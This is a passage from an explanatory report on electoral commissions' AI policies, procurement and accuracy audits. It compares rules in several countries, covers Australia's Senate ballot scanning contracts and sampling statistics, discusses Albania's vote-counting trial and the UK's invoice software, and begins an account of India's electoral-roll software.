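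Local officials would struggle to follow all of the EAC's guide at once. The EAC tells staff never to put unpublished information into an AI tool, but it suggests drafting internal memos as a good first project, and most of what goes into those memos is unpublished. In one case study, an office gave AI a spreadsheet of poll workers' skills and preferences, along with constraints on their assignments, which can include who cannot work with whom. The guide does not mention staff replacing the names with codes, and unless they did, they broke its rule against entering personal information.

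### The five sets of rules compared

The entries below cover what the five bodies have published or described to researchers. Some also have internal policies that may go further.

| | Mexico (INE) | Australia | Victoria | United Kingdom | United States (EAC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-tool list | Yes; staff may use nothing else | Yes; the statement names the main tools | Refers to approved tools but names none | Policy in draft | Promised |
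| Forbidden functions | None reported; limits on sensitive data | Voting and counting are manual; no AI in dealings with the public | Running elections; determining results | None reported | Some uses, in an internal policy |
| Human review | Required, especially where voters' rights are affected | Staff told not to rely on unreviewed output | Always | In all processes | Periodic, "where feasible" |
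| Public disclosure | Guidelines public; no public tool list reported | Statement, updated at least yearly | Undated statement | None reported | Yearly inventory promised |
| Accountable person | AI unit advises; no single person reported | First assistant commissioner; chief information officer as chief AI officer | Electoral Commissioner | Chief executive chairs the Working Group | Chief AI officer; chief information officer can revoke approval |
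| Testing before use | Technical review of each system | Assurance assessment | Assessment of accuracy and fairness | Two approval stages; no set test reported | Checklist; testing for high-impact uses |
| Duty to report errors | None reported | None; new high-risk uses go to a government agency | None; staff address bias as it arises | None reported | None; unsafe uses stop until fixed |

The five bodies broadly agree on approval before use and human review, but none has published a duty to report errors. The Australian duty to notify the Digital Transformation Agency comes closest, but it covers plans for high-risk uses, not mistakes. The EAC will suspend a use that fails minimum safeguards and draw up a plan to fix it, but has no stated obligation to tell the people affected. An employee who found that an AI tool had sent a voter a letter with the wrong deadline could correct only that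 letter and still comply with every published rule, and nobody would learn whether other voters had received the same error.

Redress is rare elsewhere too. Gómez and Martínez Elebi found that concern about privacy, bias and transparency came up in almost every country they studied, but clear mechanisms for audit, external control or repairing harm came up much less often. Colombia's registry is an exception because it reports having procedures for remedying harm from its AI projects. It also keeps sensitive information on its own servers.

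### Intentions and practice

These documents are better evidence of what the institutions intend than of what their staff do. The EAC's plan mostly describes future work, as do many of Victoria's promises. The AI specialists whom International IDEA interviewed in Mexico, Australia and the United Kingdom are the people most likely to know the rules and to believe that colleagues follow them. None of the five institutions has published the results of an audit that checked whether staff kept to the approved tools. The Australian commission says that its internal audits look for non-compliance, and a summary of one would be more useful evidence than several pages of principles.

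An approved list can also miss AI that staff never asked for. The EAC expects to get most of its AI by buying it or through features built into software it already owns. When a supplier adds an assistant to a word processor in a routine update, no employee has chosen a new tool, so nobody fills in a form unless the commission has a way to review updates.

The documents are still more than public relations. Australia's commission could more easily have said nothing, but its successive statements show that it moved from a trial and a private Copilot in January 2025 to Copilot Chat for all staff thirteen months later. Journalists, losing candidates and former employees can also catch an agency that breaks a public promise. Written limits are most useful when they are specific enough for an outsider to notice a breach, so Victoria's one sentence about elections may constrain its commission more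 than a long list of principles would.

### Whether anyone can check human review

All five sets of rules rely mainly on human review. The commissions usually promise that AI will only assist and a person will decide. None of the five has published who reviews the output, what share of it they look at or how long they spend on each item, which outsiders would need to know to check that promise.

The value of a rule requiring human review depends on how long reviewers spend on each output. INE can receive 2,000 letters in a day. If AI drafted every reply and a lawyer spent five minutes checking each one, the review would take about 167 hours, or 21 lawyers working eight-hour days. At one minute each, it would take about four lawyers. Both arrangements satisfy a rule that a person reviews all outputs, but in one minute a lawyer can do little more than see whether a reply looks plausible, and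 a language model's mistakes usually look plausible.

Reviewers also tend to trust a tool that is usually right. Gómez and Martínez Elebi warn that AI can make staff dependent on automated recommendations even when the software only supports a decision. A commission could easily measure this by recording how often reviewers change or reject an output. If they almost never do, either the tool is excellent or they have stopped checking its output carefully. Adding a few deliberately wrong drafts to the queue would help to show which. This applies the EAC's advice on forecasting, which is to test on cases where the answer is already known, to the reviewers themselves.

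The Nigerian commission's system logs who decided each removal from the electoral roll and when. An auditor could use the log to see whether an officer had approved hundreds of removals in an hour, although it does not prove that the decisions were right. The rules in Mexico, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States do not make reviewers' work visible in this way.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains much of what these rules lack. Organisations using systems it classes as high-risk must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Public bodies must assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and providers must report serious incidents to the authorities. When a system identifies people remotely by their biometrics, the Act generally forbids acting on a match until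 at least two people have separately confirmed it.

Most of the software that commissions use themselves seems to fall outside the high-risk list. The list's entry under democratic processes covers AI intended for "influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or people's voting behaviour. It is aimed at manipulation and excludes tools whose output does not reach voters directly, such as software for organising a campaign. Programs that look for duplicates on the roll or read ballots are not intended to influence the outcome, even if their mistakes do. An official chatbot that urges people to vote is a harder case, because turning out is arguably a form of voting behaviour.

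Other entries on the EU's list of high-risk AI uses cover a few electoral tools. Remote biometric identification is listed, but a face check that only confirms that a voter is who they claim to be is exempt. AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law is also listed. That entry would matter to an electoral court like Brazil's if an EU country had one. It probably doesn't apply to Estonia's State Electoral Office, which uses a legal search tool for complaints but is not a court. The European Commission can add uses under the existing headings, so it could add roll-matching software without a new law.

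The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this list until December 2027 at the latest. An electoral authority should therefore check the current text and not rely on guides from when the Act passed. A separate duty to disclose deepfakes, which took effect in August 2026, also covers public bodies. It might not have applied to a video like INE's, because the Act defines a deepfake as resembling "existing persons", and it is unclear whether that includes a dead actor. The duty also does not require anyone's consent, and Mexico's voice actors took to the street over the lack of consent.

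## How commissions choose and buy AI tools

Tenders and contracts are more concrete than AI policies because suppliers need to know the task, the deadline and the amount of work before they can bid. Some governments also publish the price. Approval procedures are useful too, because they show who can refuse a tool and what those people see before they decide.

### Approval in Mexico, South Africa and the Philippines

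At Mexico's INE, a department that wants a tool first decides whether to build it in-house or buy it. It then asks INE's technology governance group for a technical opinion and submits documents on what the system does, its risks, the data it needs and whether it complies with INE's principles. Only proposals that pass this review go to the acquisition committee. According to International IDEA, the Executive Secretary leads that committee, and its members come from the technology group and departments such as voter registration, party oversight and administration.

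This procedure gives people who run elections a vote on election software. INE also holds bought tools to the same standards of transparency, security and human oversight as its own, partly to avoid depending on vendors. The weak point is that the technology group writes the technical opinion, has seats on the committee that receives it, and plans to use the institute's future data lake for its own modelling. International IDEA does not mention any proposal that INE has turned down.

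International IDEA reports that South Africa's Independent Electoral Commission (IEC) uses AI only where it solves a defined problem at a reasonable cost. A department or the IT staff can suggest an idea. The commission then prepares a project plan and a budget estimate, and IT staff and business analysts compare building the tool with buying it. Next, IT staff write a proof of concept that must state the tool's purpose and show what it would add. After that, the commission pilots the tool in a controlled environment, and the deputy chief executive approves it if the results are good.

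The sequence seems to have slowed the adoption of at least one tool. The IEC is testing software that reads handwritten result forms. The tests use data from past elections, and the IEC will not use the software in the local government elections of 2026–27.

However, the IEC's first AI tools came through Microsoft licences it already had. Since August 2025 it has used Microsoft's Azure Vision to check the identity documents people upload when registering online, and has processed more than 200,000 of them. Its office assistant is also from Microsoft, and it is exploring Microsoft products for reading result forms and moving results between databases. The commission can easily make a financial case for a feature it has already paid for, and it doesn't have to compare that feature with a rival's product.

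The Philippine commission, COMELEC, bought AI tools before it began work on standards for buying them. Around the 2025 elections, it worked with two government agencies and used a commercial "social listening" platform, which follows what people post online, to find viral misinformation, detect threats and gauge public sentiment. In February 2026, it began planning to add purchasing standards and to make clear who is responsible for decisions made with AI's help.

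A social listening platform would be a good first test of those standards. Software that gauges public sentiment during an election collects citizens' political opinions, so COMELEC needs to know what data the supplier keeps and who else can buy it. International IDEA doesn't name the supplier or give the price.

### Australia's AI strategy and test platform

In late 2025 the Australian Electoral Commission invited firms to bid to write its generative AI strategy. According to Australian Tenders' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enablement Strategy*, the winner would also set out possible uses and technology choices, and prepare a roadmap and a business case. The business case had to estimate costs and list any further purchases, staff training and governance the commission would need. Work was to start on 23 February 2026 and last twelve weeks, with a possible one-month extension. iTnews' *Australian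 Electoral Commission hits go on generative AI* therefore expected drafts by mid-June, and reported that the commission declined to comment.

The tender is more ambitious than the transparency statement that the commission published in February 2026. The commission was already asking what a larger programme would cost, and it wanted an outside firm to propose both the programme's governance and the list of things to buy. A consultancy that hopes to win later work has little reason to keep that list short. The listing gives no budget or winner. In early 2026 International IDEA expected the commission to publish the finished strategy later in the year.

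Contracts that don't mention AI may also shape how the commission uses it. The consultancy EY is building the commission a platform to manage its core data, under a contract that runs to November 2028 and can be extended to 2034, according to iTnews' *AEC taps EY for master data management platform*. The commission is considering combining this kind of data work with AI to analyse enrolment patterns and suggest how to divide resources among polling places. If it does, it will have settled much of an AI tool's design before anyone proposes the tool.

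Australia's Department of Finance runs GovAI, a secure platform where agencies can test AI ideas before they build or buy anything, while keeping their data under government rules. The government designed GovAI partly to reduce dependence on suppliers, and the commission plans to use it for prototypes.

A neutral test platform lets staff try competing models on the same task before a salesperson persuades them. It helps much less once staff have bought a product and built their habits and documents around it. The commission chose its two main tools, GitHub Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot, both owned by Microsoft, before it began prototyping on GovAI.

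### Digitising Senate ballots

The best-documented purchase predates generative AI. Since 2016 the Australian Electoral Commission has paid a company to scan Senate ballot papers and read voters' numbered preferences with optical character recognition. In January 2018 the Australian National Audit Office published a detailed report on the first contract.

Australia's Parliament changed the Senate voting rules in March 2016, fifteen weeks before polling day, and the electoral commission doubted that staff could type in every preference by hand. It asked one supplier, Fuji Xerox Businessforce, for a quote. The commission already had an agreement with the company, valued at A$1.3 million over four years, to scan the lists on which polling staff mark off voters. It amended that agreement to cover the Senate work, for up to A$27.2 million. The commission reported the purchase as an open tender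 because the original agreement had come from one, but the auditors treated it as a limited tender.

On 13 June the commission's executives chose scanning over manual entry on the basis of a 31-page report that contained no cost estimates. The commission told the supplier that day and asked it for an estimate the next, which left the commission in a poor position to bargain. By 7 June the Electoral Commissioner had also asked for a person to view every ballot, and in the redesigned system an operator typed in each one without seeing the software's reading. Commissions often promise human review but rarely publish its cost. In this case, the auditors put the direct cost of the change at between A$6.6 million and A$8.6 million, or roughly a quarter to a third of the contract.

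The commission defended its 2016 purchase by saying that it had three months to build a new system for some 15 million votes, and that failure would have been catastrophic for the country's government. That is a fair defence, but the argument is weaker for the next purchase, in 2017. The commission rejected an open tender as too slow and instead invited quotes from four companies on a tax office panel, including the existing supplier and its parent company. It gave them 36 days to reply, although an open tender required only 25.

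The resulting contract started at A$27 million. AusTender's *Senate Scanning Solution*, the government procurement notice, lists five amendments by June 2023, four of which raised the value. CivicGraph's *FujiFilm DMS Data Management Solutions Australia*, which compiles official contract records, puts the total at A$114.7 million. IDM's *eVoting off the agenda for AEC* reports that the supplier, now called Fujifilm Data Management Solutions, was also due to handle the 2024–25 election under the same work order. The total averages about A$38 million for each of the three elections since 2018.

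The Australian Electoral Commission launched an open tender in June 2023 for the election due in 2027–28. *AEC SRC000655 Senate Ballot Paper Digitisation Solution* is a certificate that prevents complaints from suspending the purchase. It also describes the job, which is to process about 17.2 million ballot papers and 119 million preferences, usually within 27 days of polling day, on a system that must be ready by 1 August 2027.

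The same supplier seems to have won the 2023 tender too. *What does Fuji Xerox Businessforce Pty Ltd do for the Australian Government?*, another compilation of contract data, lists a newer A$43.8 million contract for scanning Senate ballots, probably from that tender. A rival would have had to find and equip its own scanning centres, because Fujifilm owns and operates the existing ones. The auditors had warned in 2018 that the commission's approach risked making it too dependent on one supplier and made it harder for others to compete later.

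### Help from technology companies

Some of the companies that help commissions have a stake in what voters see during a campaign, though Fujifilm has no obvious one. For the 2025 elections in the Philippines, TikTok set up an election hub for voters, and Meta increased its AI-driven moderation and worked with local fact-checkers. Social media companies also trained COMELEC's specialists to detect AI-generated material and protect accounts, while the commission had to police campaign material on those same platforms. If a company is slow to remove an illegal video, officials have to put pressure on a partner that trains their staff and supplies some of their tools.

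Australia's commission depends on technology companies to reach the public as well as to supply its software. Search engines now answer many questions with AI summaries, so fewer people visit its website. The commission is restructuring its pages so that AI search tools can read them more easily.

Companies also fund advice to commissions. International IDEA's *AI for Electoral Actors* describes the training programme behind its five workshops. The Societal Resilience Fund, which Microsoft and OpenAI set up, pays for the programme. Microsoft is also a partner in the library of commission profiles, the main source for the Mexican, South African and Philippine procedures described above.

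The argument for such help is mostly practical. International IDEA reports that the companies' monitoring systems, analytical tools and training would have been beyond COMELEC's resources. Panama's tribunal lacked the time and money even for a chatbot. Without outside money, many commissions would get no training and would learn about AI from sales presentations. The programme's stated subjects include human rights and discrimination, and its workshops found that few participating organisations had any ethics review for new technology, a finding that a company interested only in selling more software would have little reason to publicise.

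Even if everyone involved is honest, a course that AI companies pay for will tend to teach officials how to use AI responsibly, and may spend less time on whether they need it or how to negotiate a lower price. Commissions may also hesitate to criticise a firm that has trained their staff. International IDEA does discuss dependence on vendors in its Mexican and Australian profiles, so its funding has not stopped it from covering the subject. But its Mexican, South African and Philippine profiles omit prices and contract terms, the details an official planning a similar purchase would most want to see. The commissions may not have disclosed them.

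The risk is greatest when the same company funds the advice and sells the product. A commission can accept the company's training and still write its purchasing standards without the company's help. It should also publicly disclose any free tools or credits it receives, along with its paid contracts.

### Contract terms that matter

Four kinds of contract terms would give a commission some control after it has bought an AI tool. Audit rights let it inspect logs and test the system with its own examples. Terms on data use should prevent the supplier from keeping voters' records or training other products on them. A duty to report errors should cover faults that the supplier discovers through other customers, because the commission cannot see those itself. Exit terms should require the supplier to return and delete data and help a new supplier take over.

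The fullest published example is the 2018 Senate contract, which the Australian Electoral Commission released in edited form under freedom of information law, withholding text under exemptions that protect business secrets and personal privacy. The commission's *Senate Scanning Solution Statement of Requirement 2018* sets out the work, but many of its sections are blank. Its *FOI Request LEX3844, Schedule of Released Documents* also includes a 31-page work order that contains little besides headings. The table compares the edited 2018 contract with what the auditors found in the 2016 contract.

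| Term | 2016 contract | 2018 contract, as released |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | User lists and security settings were available, but the commission did not collect them | Supplier must support testing; most details are blank |
| Data use | Commission owned the data; supplier had to delete it on written notice; no duty to meet government security standards | Supplier must protect data to an agreed standard; no readable clause on reuse |
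| Error reporting | Commission had no count of disagreements between software and operators | Supplier must report differences in the number of papers; service levels are blank |
| Exit | Commission did not own the system and had no claim on equipment it had helped pay for | Section on services after the election is blank |

The released papers therefore contain parts of the first three terms but nothing readable on the fourth. The 2018 contract also requires the captured preferences to match each voter's marks exactly, but the public cannot see what happens if they differ.

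Good contract terms also help little if the commission doesn't enforce them. The 2016 contract let the commission order the supplier to delete its data, but the commission didn't approve deletion of the last files until July 2017, after the supplier reminded it. Storage cost about A$13,800 a month. When the auditors asked for some of the main purchasing documents, the commission had to get them from the supplier.

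For later elections, the law has filled part of the gap by requiring a statistical check of the Senate ballots. AusTender's *Senate Ballot Paper assurance* is a tender for an independent provider to carry out this check. Having one company scan the ballots and another check them protects better against errors than asking a supplier to report its own mistakes.

Less information is public about the terms of other contracts. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Senate Order* (2026) explains that federal agencies must each year list their contracts worth A$100,000 or more and state whether any provisions are confidential. Many AI subscriptions cost less than that. Startup Daily reports that Australia's Treasury bought a year of OpenAI's software for A$50,000 without seeking other bids, because the rules require competitive bidding only from A$80,000.

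## Trials and audits of tools that read ballots and invoices

Approval procedures and contracts describe how a tool should perform, but measuring how often it errs requires comparing its output with correct answers. Few commissions have done this in public. Albania compared ballot-reading software with a full hand count. Australia checks a random sample of paper ballots against its computer records. The UK's Electoral Commission is relying on its staff to correct its invoice software's errors.

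### Albania's hand count

Albanian law requires the Central Election Commission to try a new electoral technology in 3 per cent of a district's polling stations before using it widely. The commission must first hold a public hearing where parties, civil society groups, journalists and private citizens can question the project. If the trial goes well, the commission's regulatory arm and the State Election Commissioner approve technical standards for the system.

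International IDEA reports that the commission tried vote-counting software under this procedure in one of the five municipalities that voted in the partial mayoral elections of 2025. Polling staff held each ballot up to be scanned, and the software analysed the image and recorded the vote. Staff also counted all the ballots by hand.

The software recorded ballots accurately at first. But counting starts at the end of a long day, and tired staff began to hurry. When they held up a ballot too briefly, the software recorded the vote twice. The commission solved this by posting people to check that counters held each ballot up for long enough.

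The software also failed to record valid votes that looked slightly unusual, such as those with an oversized tick, and it missed more of them as the night went on. International IDEA has published two explanations for the increase. Its profile of Albania attributes it to wear on the counting tables, where handling had rubbed away marked lines that the system used. A shorter International IDEA article attributes it to fading marks on the ballots themselves. Worn tables are the more likely cause, because the profile is more specific and draws on interviews with the commission's specialists. A commission can repaint worn tables, but faded ballots would also cause problems in a hand recount.

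A laboratory test would probably have missed both faults, because such tests usually use clean ballots held still by someone who is not tired. The faults appeared only after hours of handling paper, and the commission would have recorded a success if it had ended its trial early in the evening. South Africa's tests on result forms from past elections have the same limit. They can measure how well software reads handwriting, but not how staff will use it late at night.

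International IDEA reports that the software's final results matched the hand count almost 100 per cent, but gives neither the number of ballots nor the number of discrepancies. The match is also weaker evidence than it seems, because double-counted and missed ballots offset each other in the total. If the software counts ten ballots twice in a polling station with 500 voters and misses ten others, it still reports 500 votes. Comparing the two records ballot by ballot would expose all twenty errors, which a comparison of totals might miss.

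Party representatives urged the commission to delay releasing the software's results to avoid creating distrust in the technology. Ilirjan Celibashi, the State Election Commissioner, still sees counting as the most useful role for AI. In Euronews Albania's *Artificial Intelligence in the 2027 Elections* (2025), Celibashi conceded that someone would still have to show each ballot to a camera. The software would therefore depend on tired people at the end of election day.

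### How Australia reads Senate ballots

Australian voters number their Senate choices in order of preference, and the count transfers votes between candidates according to those numbers. They can number parties above a line on the ballot paper or individual candidates below it. In the 2016 and 2019 elections, a vote below the line was valid only if each number from 1 to 6 appeared exactly once, while a vote above the line needed only a single 1. If a later number is missing or repeated, the count excludes it and every preference after it.

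Polling staff count first preferences by hand on election night, then seal the papers in containers and send them to a central site. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Central Senate Scrutiny* (2024) sets out what happens there:

1. A contractor scans each paper, and optical character recognition reads the numbers.
2. An operator checks any paper with unclear or unusual marks.
3. A second operator types in every preference on every paper without seeing the earlier reading.
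4. A computer compares the two versions and sends any disagreement to the commission's staff, who settle it.
5. The system applies a digital signature to each record, so that later changes are detectable.

Scrutineers, whom the candidates appoint, can watch these steps and challenge decisions.

The commission added the expensive third step in 2016. According to iTnews' *AEC cops flak for senate vote count system*, the national auditors linked that decision to a missed testing deadline and an accuracy of only 59 per cent. Tom Rogers, then the electoral commissioner, replied that the commission added the step to maintain confidence in the results, not because it doubted the automated process. Australia relies on software much less than a phrase like "scanned count" suggests.

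### The 2025 sample

Scrutineers can watch the operators, but they cannot see whether a scanner copied a ballot paper accurately or a database stored it correctly. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) therefore proposed a statistical check of a random sample of the paper ballots. Parliament made such a check compulsory in 2021, with a minimum of 5,000 ballot papers when the Senate election coincides with a general election.

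The consultancy EY did the check at the 3 May 2025 election. The Australian Bureau of Statistics had recommended sampling rates from one paper in 3,000 in New South Wales and Victoria to one in 120 in the Northern Territory. EY picked containers, then three batches of 50 papers from each, then five papers from each batch. According to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Methodology for the Ballot Paper Assurance Sampling Process* (2024), neither the contractor nor the commission's staff would know which containers EY had chosen until the scanning was over, so nobody could take extra care with them.

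EY checked whether each ballot paper matched its scanned image and whether the voter's numbers matched the electronic record. EY's *Senate Ballot Paper Assurance* (2025) reports 44 mismatches, or "exceptions", among 11,408 papers.

| Exception | Papers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Record contained no image of the paper | 3 | Not reported |
| Damaged paper, with a placeholder scanned instead | 4 | None; preferences were correct |
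| Preferences cut off too early | 16 | Later choices lost |
| Preferences continued too far | 6 | Choices counted that should not have been |
| Valid vote recorded as invalid | 4 | Whole vote lost |
| Invalid vote recorded as valid | 1 | Vote wrongly counted |
| Choices above the line used instead of those below | 1 | Wrong set of choices counted |
| Other marks recorded wrongly | 9 | None |

Thirteen of the 44 did not affect the count. The other 31 were 0.27 per cent of the sample, and most were hard cases involving unclear handwriting or voters who had not followed the numbering instructions.

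There were 44 exceptions among the 11,408 sampled ballot papers, a rate of 0.39 per cent, so 99.61 per cent matched. For a simple random sample, the usual margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.00386 × 0.99614 ÷ 11,408), or about 0.11 percentage points, and the true match rate would probably lie between 99.50 and 99.73 per cent. But the Australian Electoral Commission's *Senate ballot paper sampling outcomes statement* (2025) gives a range of 99.42 to 99.67 per cent and a national exception rate of 0.44 per cent.

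The difference arises because EY sampled the states at different rates. Tasmania and the two territories supplied 32 per cent of the sample but only 5 per cent of the nation's ballot papers. New South Wales, which had the highest exception rate at 0.62 per cent, supplied 16 per cent of the sample but 32 per cent of the papers. The simple calculation therefore gives too much weight to Tasmania and the territories and too little to New South Wales. EY corrected for this by multiplying each state's rate by its number of papers and adding the results, which gave an estimated 72,256 exceptions among 16,438,494 papers, or 0.44 per cent.

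The official range for exceptions, 0.33–0.58 per cent, is still slightly too narrow. It is what a standard formula gives for a rate of 0.44 per cent in one simple random sample of 11,408 papers, but the papers came from eight separate samples. Allowing for this widens the range to roughly 0.28–0.60 per cent. The papers were also taken five at a time from a batch, which could widen the range further if errors occur in clusters. These corrections do not suggest that the process is inaccurate.

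### Errors in a close contest

An error rate of 0.44 per cent is harmless if a candidate wins by 5 per cent, but some Senate seats are much closer. *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (Blom, Stark and colleagues, 2022) searched for the smallest change in votes that would alter each state's result in 2022. The smallest it found in Victoria was 9,341 votes, or 0.24 per cent. An independent auditor that year found exceptions in 0.45 per cent of the papers it sampled. Errors would have had to favour one side heavily to change the result, so this rate does not mean the wrong candidate won.

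New South Wales had a similar problem in 2025, when the last candidate to win a seat finished 17,326 votes ahead of the runner-up and EY estimated that the state had between 18,198 and 57,535 exceptions. Blom and colleagues advise officials to investigate the errors when even the lower estimate exceeds the margin, and say they may have to re-examine all the paper ballots.

The commission asked the statistics bureau how likely it was that exceptions had changed the last seat in New South Wales, Victoria or Western Australia. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Senate Election 2025* (2025) gives this formula:

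z = d(1 − r) ÷ √(4Nr ÷ (K − 1))

Here d is the gap between the last two candidates, r is the highest plausible exception rate, N is the number of votes the two received and K is the number of candidates between whom errors might move votes. With K set at 2, the denominator for New South Wales is about 235 votes. Random errors would typically shift the gap by a few hundred votes at most, because errors that hurt one candidate mostly cancel those that hurt the other. The gap was about 73 times the typical shift, and the bureau calls the chance of a different winner "incalculably small". It reached the same conclusion for the other two states.

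That result depends on the assumption that errors do not favour anyone. In *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral*, Blom, Conway and colleagues (2020) showed how the assumption can fail. They took the published ballots from the 2016 and 2019 Senate elections, added random errors and recounted the votes 1,000 times for each error rate.

With error rates of up to 1 per cent per digit, the result changed in only one of the sixteen contests, Tasmania in 2016. There Nick McKim of the Greens had beaten Kate McCulloch of One Nation to the last seat by 141 votes. McCulloch won more often as the error rate rose, and consistently at 1 per cent. This happened because McKim's supporters were more likely to vote below the line, where a vote needs six correct numbers and a random misreading is more likely to invalidate it. More than 80 per cent of the ballots that favoured McCulloch over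 McKim were above the line, compared with less than 70 per cent of those that favoured McKim. When the researchers applied the same rule to both types of vote, the bias mostly disappeared.

The real error rate seems to be lower than 1 per cent per digit. Blom and colleagues estimated it at 0.01 to 0.38 per cent, partly from an experiment in which fifteen colleagues kept private copies of their own 2019 votes and then looked for them in the commission's published data. Twelve found an exact match, and three found one preference recorded differently, though some of these differences may have been the voters' own slips. The sample was tiny, but it covered the whole process from the voter's intention to the published file, which an official audit does not.

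Of the 37 reading errors that EY found in 2025, 20 cut off a voter's preferences or discarded a valid vote, which can hurt some candidates more than others. EY saw no sign of bias, but 37 errors spread over eight contests are too few to reveal a moderate bias. In New South Wales, the winner's large margin is a better reason to trust the result. The last two candidates held about a quarter of the state's vote, so about 7,700 of the estimated 32,236 exceptions would have involved them. Even if each had cost the runner-up a vote, the winner would still have been ahead.

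### Criticism from Vanessa Teague and the commission's reply

Vanessa Teague, a cryptographer who studies election security, supported the 2021 law and co-wrote both papers by Blom and colleagues. While Parliament was considering the law, she asked for two additions: a method of random selection that scrutineers could verify, and a rule for what happens if the sample contains more errors than expected. Blom and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the law left both points open. It does not explicitly require a random sample, define "statistically significant" or set an acceptable error rate.

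Under their proposed audit, the commission would scan a batch and give scrutineers the electronic preferences, so that nobody could alter them later. Someone would then roll dice in front of the scrutineers and enter the result into published software, which would pick the papers to check. Anyone could rerun the software to confirm the choice. The 2025 method also hid the choice of containers from the people doing the scanning, but scrutineers had to trust that EY chose them at random.

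EY also sent every potential exception to the commission for comment before deciding whether to count it. There was a good reason to consult the commission, since someone has to apply its rules on messy handwriting, but this gave the organisation under audit a say in what counted as an error. EY does not report how many potential exceptions it dropped at this stage.

The timing also weakens the audit. The Australian Electoral Commission's *2025 Federal Election Report* dates the return of the last writs, which formally ends an election, to 12 June. The commission published the audit result on 23 June, within the 14 days that the law allows. If EY had found a serious problem, the public would have learned of it after the results were official.

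The commission's defence rests on several checks. Scrutineers could watch the scanning and the audit, and the commission publishes every recorded preference, so anyone can repeat the count with their own software. It also released EY's full report and later the statistics bureau's advice, which addresses close contests.

The Australian Electoral Commission has been less open about computer security. In June 2025 Teague requested the independent assessment of the counting systems, along with the audit report and documents on its method. The commission replied in July that the request covered about 680 pages and would take at least 74 hours to process, and that it intended to refuse unless Teague narrowed the request. Teague then asked only for the audit report and a document on sampling. In August the commission released edited copies of two documents and pointed to the audit report, which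 it had since published. Teague (2025), *Report on the cyber security risk assessment*, a public record of the correspondence, describes the request for the security assessment as refused.

The Australian Electoral Commission's *Notices* confirm that accredited assessors examined the scanning and counting systems and that the commission accepted their recommendations. There is a case for withholding the full report, which could help an attacker, but a summary of how many weaknesses the assessors found and how serious they were would carry less risk. The missing detail matters because EY compared a sample of ballot papers with records in the commission's own system. If someone altered a record after that comparison, the sample would not reveal it, and the public would depend on the digital signatures and on security that outsiders cannot inspect.

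### The UK's invoice software

British parties must report their election campaign spending under nine headings and attach an invoice or receipt for anything over £200. A general election can produce more than 10,000 documents. Parties do not have to file online, so the Electoral Commission's staff sort much of the material by hand, and it can take a year to publish the full returns.

The commission is developing software that extracts the details from each document, checks that they comply with the rules and puts them into a standard format for its public database. International IDEA reports that Microsoft is helping to add an AI agent for data entry and that people will continue to oversee the process.

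*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Political Finance Oversight* (Power and Jeong, 2026), a study for International IDEA, is the main published evidence on this kind of software. It reports how fast such a tool worked but not how accurate it was. A team of four had spent two years sorting the invoices from the 2019 general election by hand, in more detail than the nine legal headings require. The researchers used the results to train an AI tool, which then analysed the 2024 returns in under a week. That week does not include the two years of sorting, although nobody has to repeat that work for each election.

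Power and Jeong are academics who helped to build and test these tools, mostly outside the commission. They could have measured accuracy by keeping back some of the hand-sorted invoices, running the tool on them and comparing the answers, but their study reports no result from such a test. They describe British work as experimental, which suggests that the commission has no settled accuracy figure.

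They propose that staff check some of the returns and sort the hardest documents themselves. They also suggest that the software could flag documents it cannot read, since required information may be missing. This would be useful, but a flag might only mean that a small party's treasurer submitted a crumpled receipt, so it should not count against the party until someone has looked at the document.

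Power and Jeong interviewed officials from nine commissions. Their other two case studies involve tools already in use. Lithuania's commission fills in parts of parties' forms automatically and detects duplicate membership fees. Its staff still remove bank and contact details from campaign contracts by hand before publication, because software that misread a contract could expose private data. Mexican parties must report spending every 72 hours, and INE uses software to match those reports with payrolls and suppliers' tax receipts. Previously, INE's staff could not check compliance during a campaign. The study gives no error rates for the tools in either country.

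Officials also told Power and Jeong that some colleagues trust AI output too much and skip the necessary checks. This is a serious problem for a system that depends on staff to correct errors. If the software reads an invoice for £12,000 as £1,200, for example, a busy reviewer may miss the error because the lower figure looks plausible. A breach of the spending limit could then go undetected even though a person had approved every entry.

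### Comparing the three designs

The Albanian, Australian and British methods detect different kinds of error.

| | Albania: full hand count alongside | Australia: random sample against paper | UK: staff correct the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the correct answer | Second count of all the ballots | Auditor reads the original paper | Reviewer's judgement, with the invoice to hand |
| Detects | Wrong totals and faults in daily use | How often records differ from paper | Errors that look odd to a reviewer |
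| Can miss | Errors that cancel out | Rare or local faults | Plausible errors and skipped documents |
| Produces an error rate | Yes, if staff compare individual ballots | Yes, with a margin of error | Only if staff log their corrections and check a random share |

A full hand count is best for a first trial, when nobody knows what might go wrong. It saves no labour, so no commission would use it permanently. Sampling suits an established system, but it is poor at finding a fault confined to one place. New South Wales needed at least 10,400 containers for its 5.2 million papers, and EY sampled 137 of them. If only one container had a problem, EY would have had at most about a 1.3 per cent chance of opening it.

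The UK's commission could adopt Australia's approach with little work. Staff could draw 400 of the 10,000 or so documents at random, type in the details without seeing the software's entries, and compare the two. If the software got eight of the 400 wrong, its overall error rate would probably be between 1 and 4 per cent. At ten minutes a document, the check would take one person a little over eight working days.

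## An incident in detail: India's electoral-roll software

India's Election Commission has published no accuracy check of the software it ran on its electoral rolls in late 2025. The software flagged more than 36 million voters in two states alone. In one of them, West Bengal, officials then issued about 14 million notices asking people to prove they were entitled to vote.

The software was part of the Special Intensive Revision (SIR), a re-verification of the rolls that the commission announced for the state of Bihar on 24 June 2025. The commission cited rapid urbanisation, migration, unreported deaths and illegal immigrants on the rolls as its reasons. Booth-level officers, local staff who each look after the voters of one polling station, took forms from house to house. On 27 October the commission extended the revision to nine more states and three union territories, according to Supreme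 Court Observer's *Challenge to the ECI's Special Intensive Revision of Electoral Rolls*, a running account of the lawsuits. Problems with the software began in this second phase.

### The duplicate finder

The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists, reports that the commission has had a program for finding duplicate voters since 2018. It compares personal details and photographs and lists people who may hold more than one voter card. The commission's manual required officials to check each case on the ground and give the voter a hearing before deleting the extra card.

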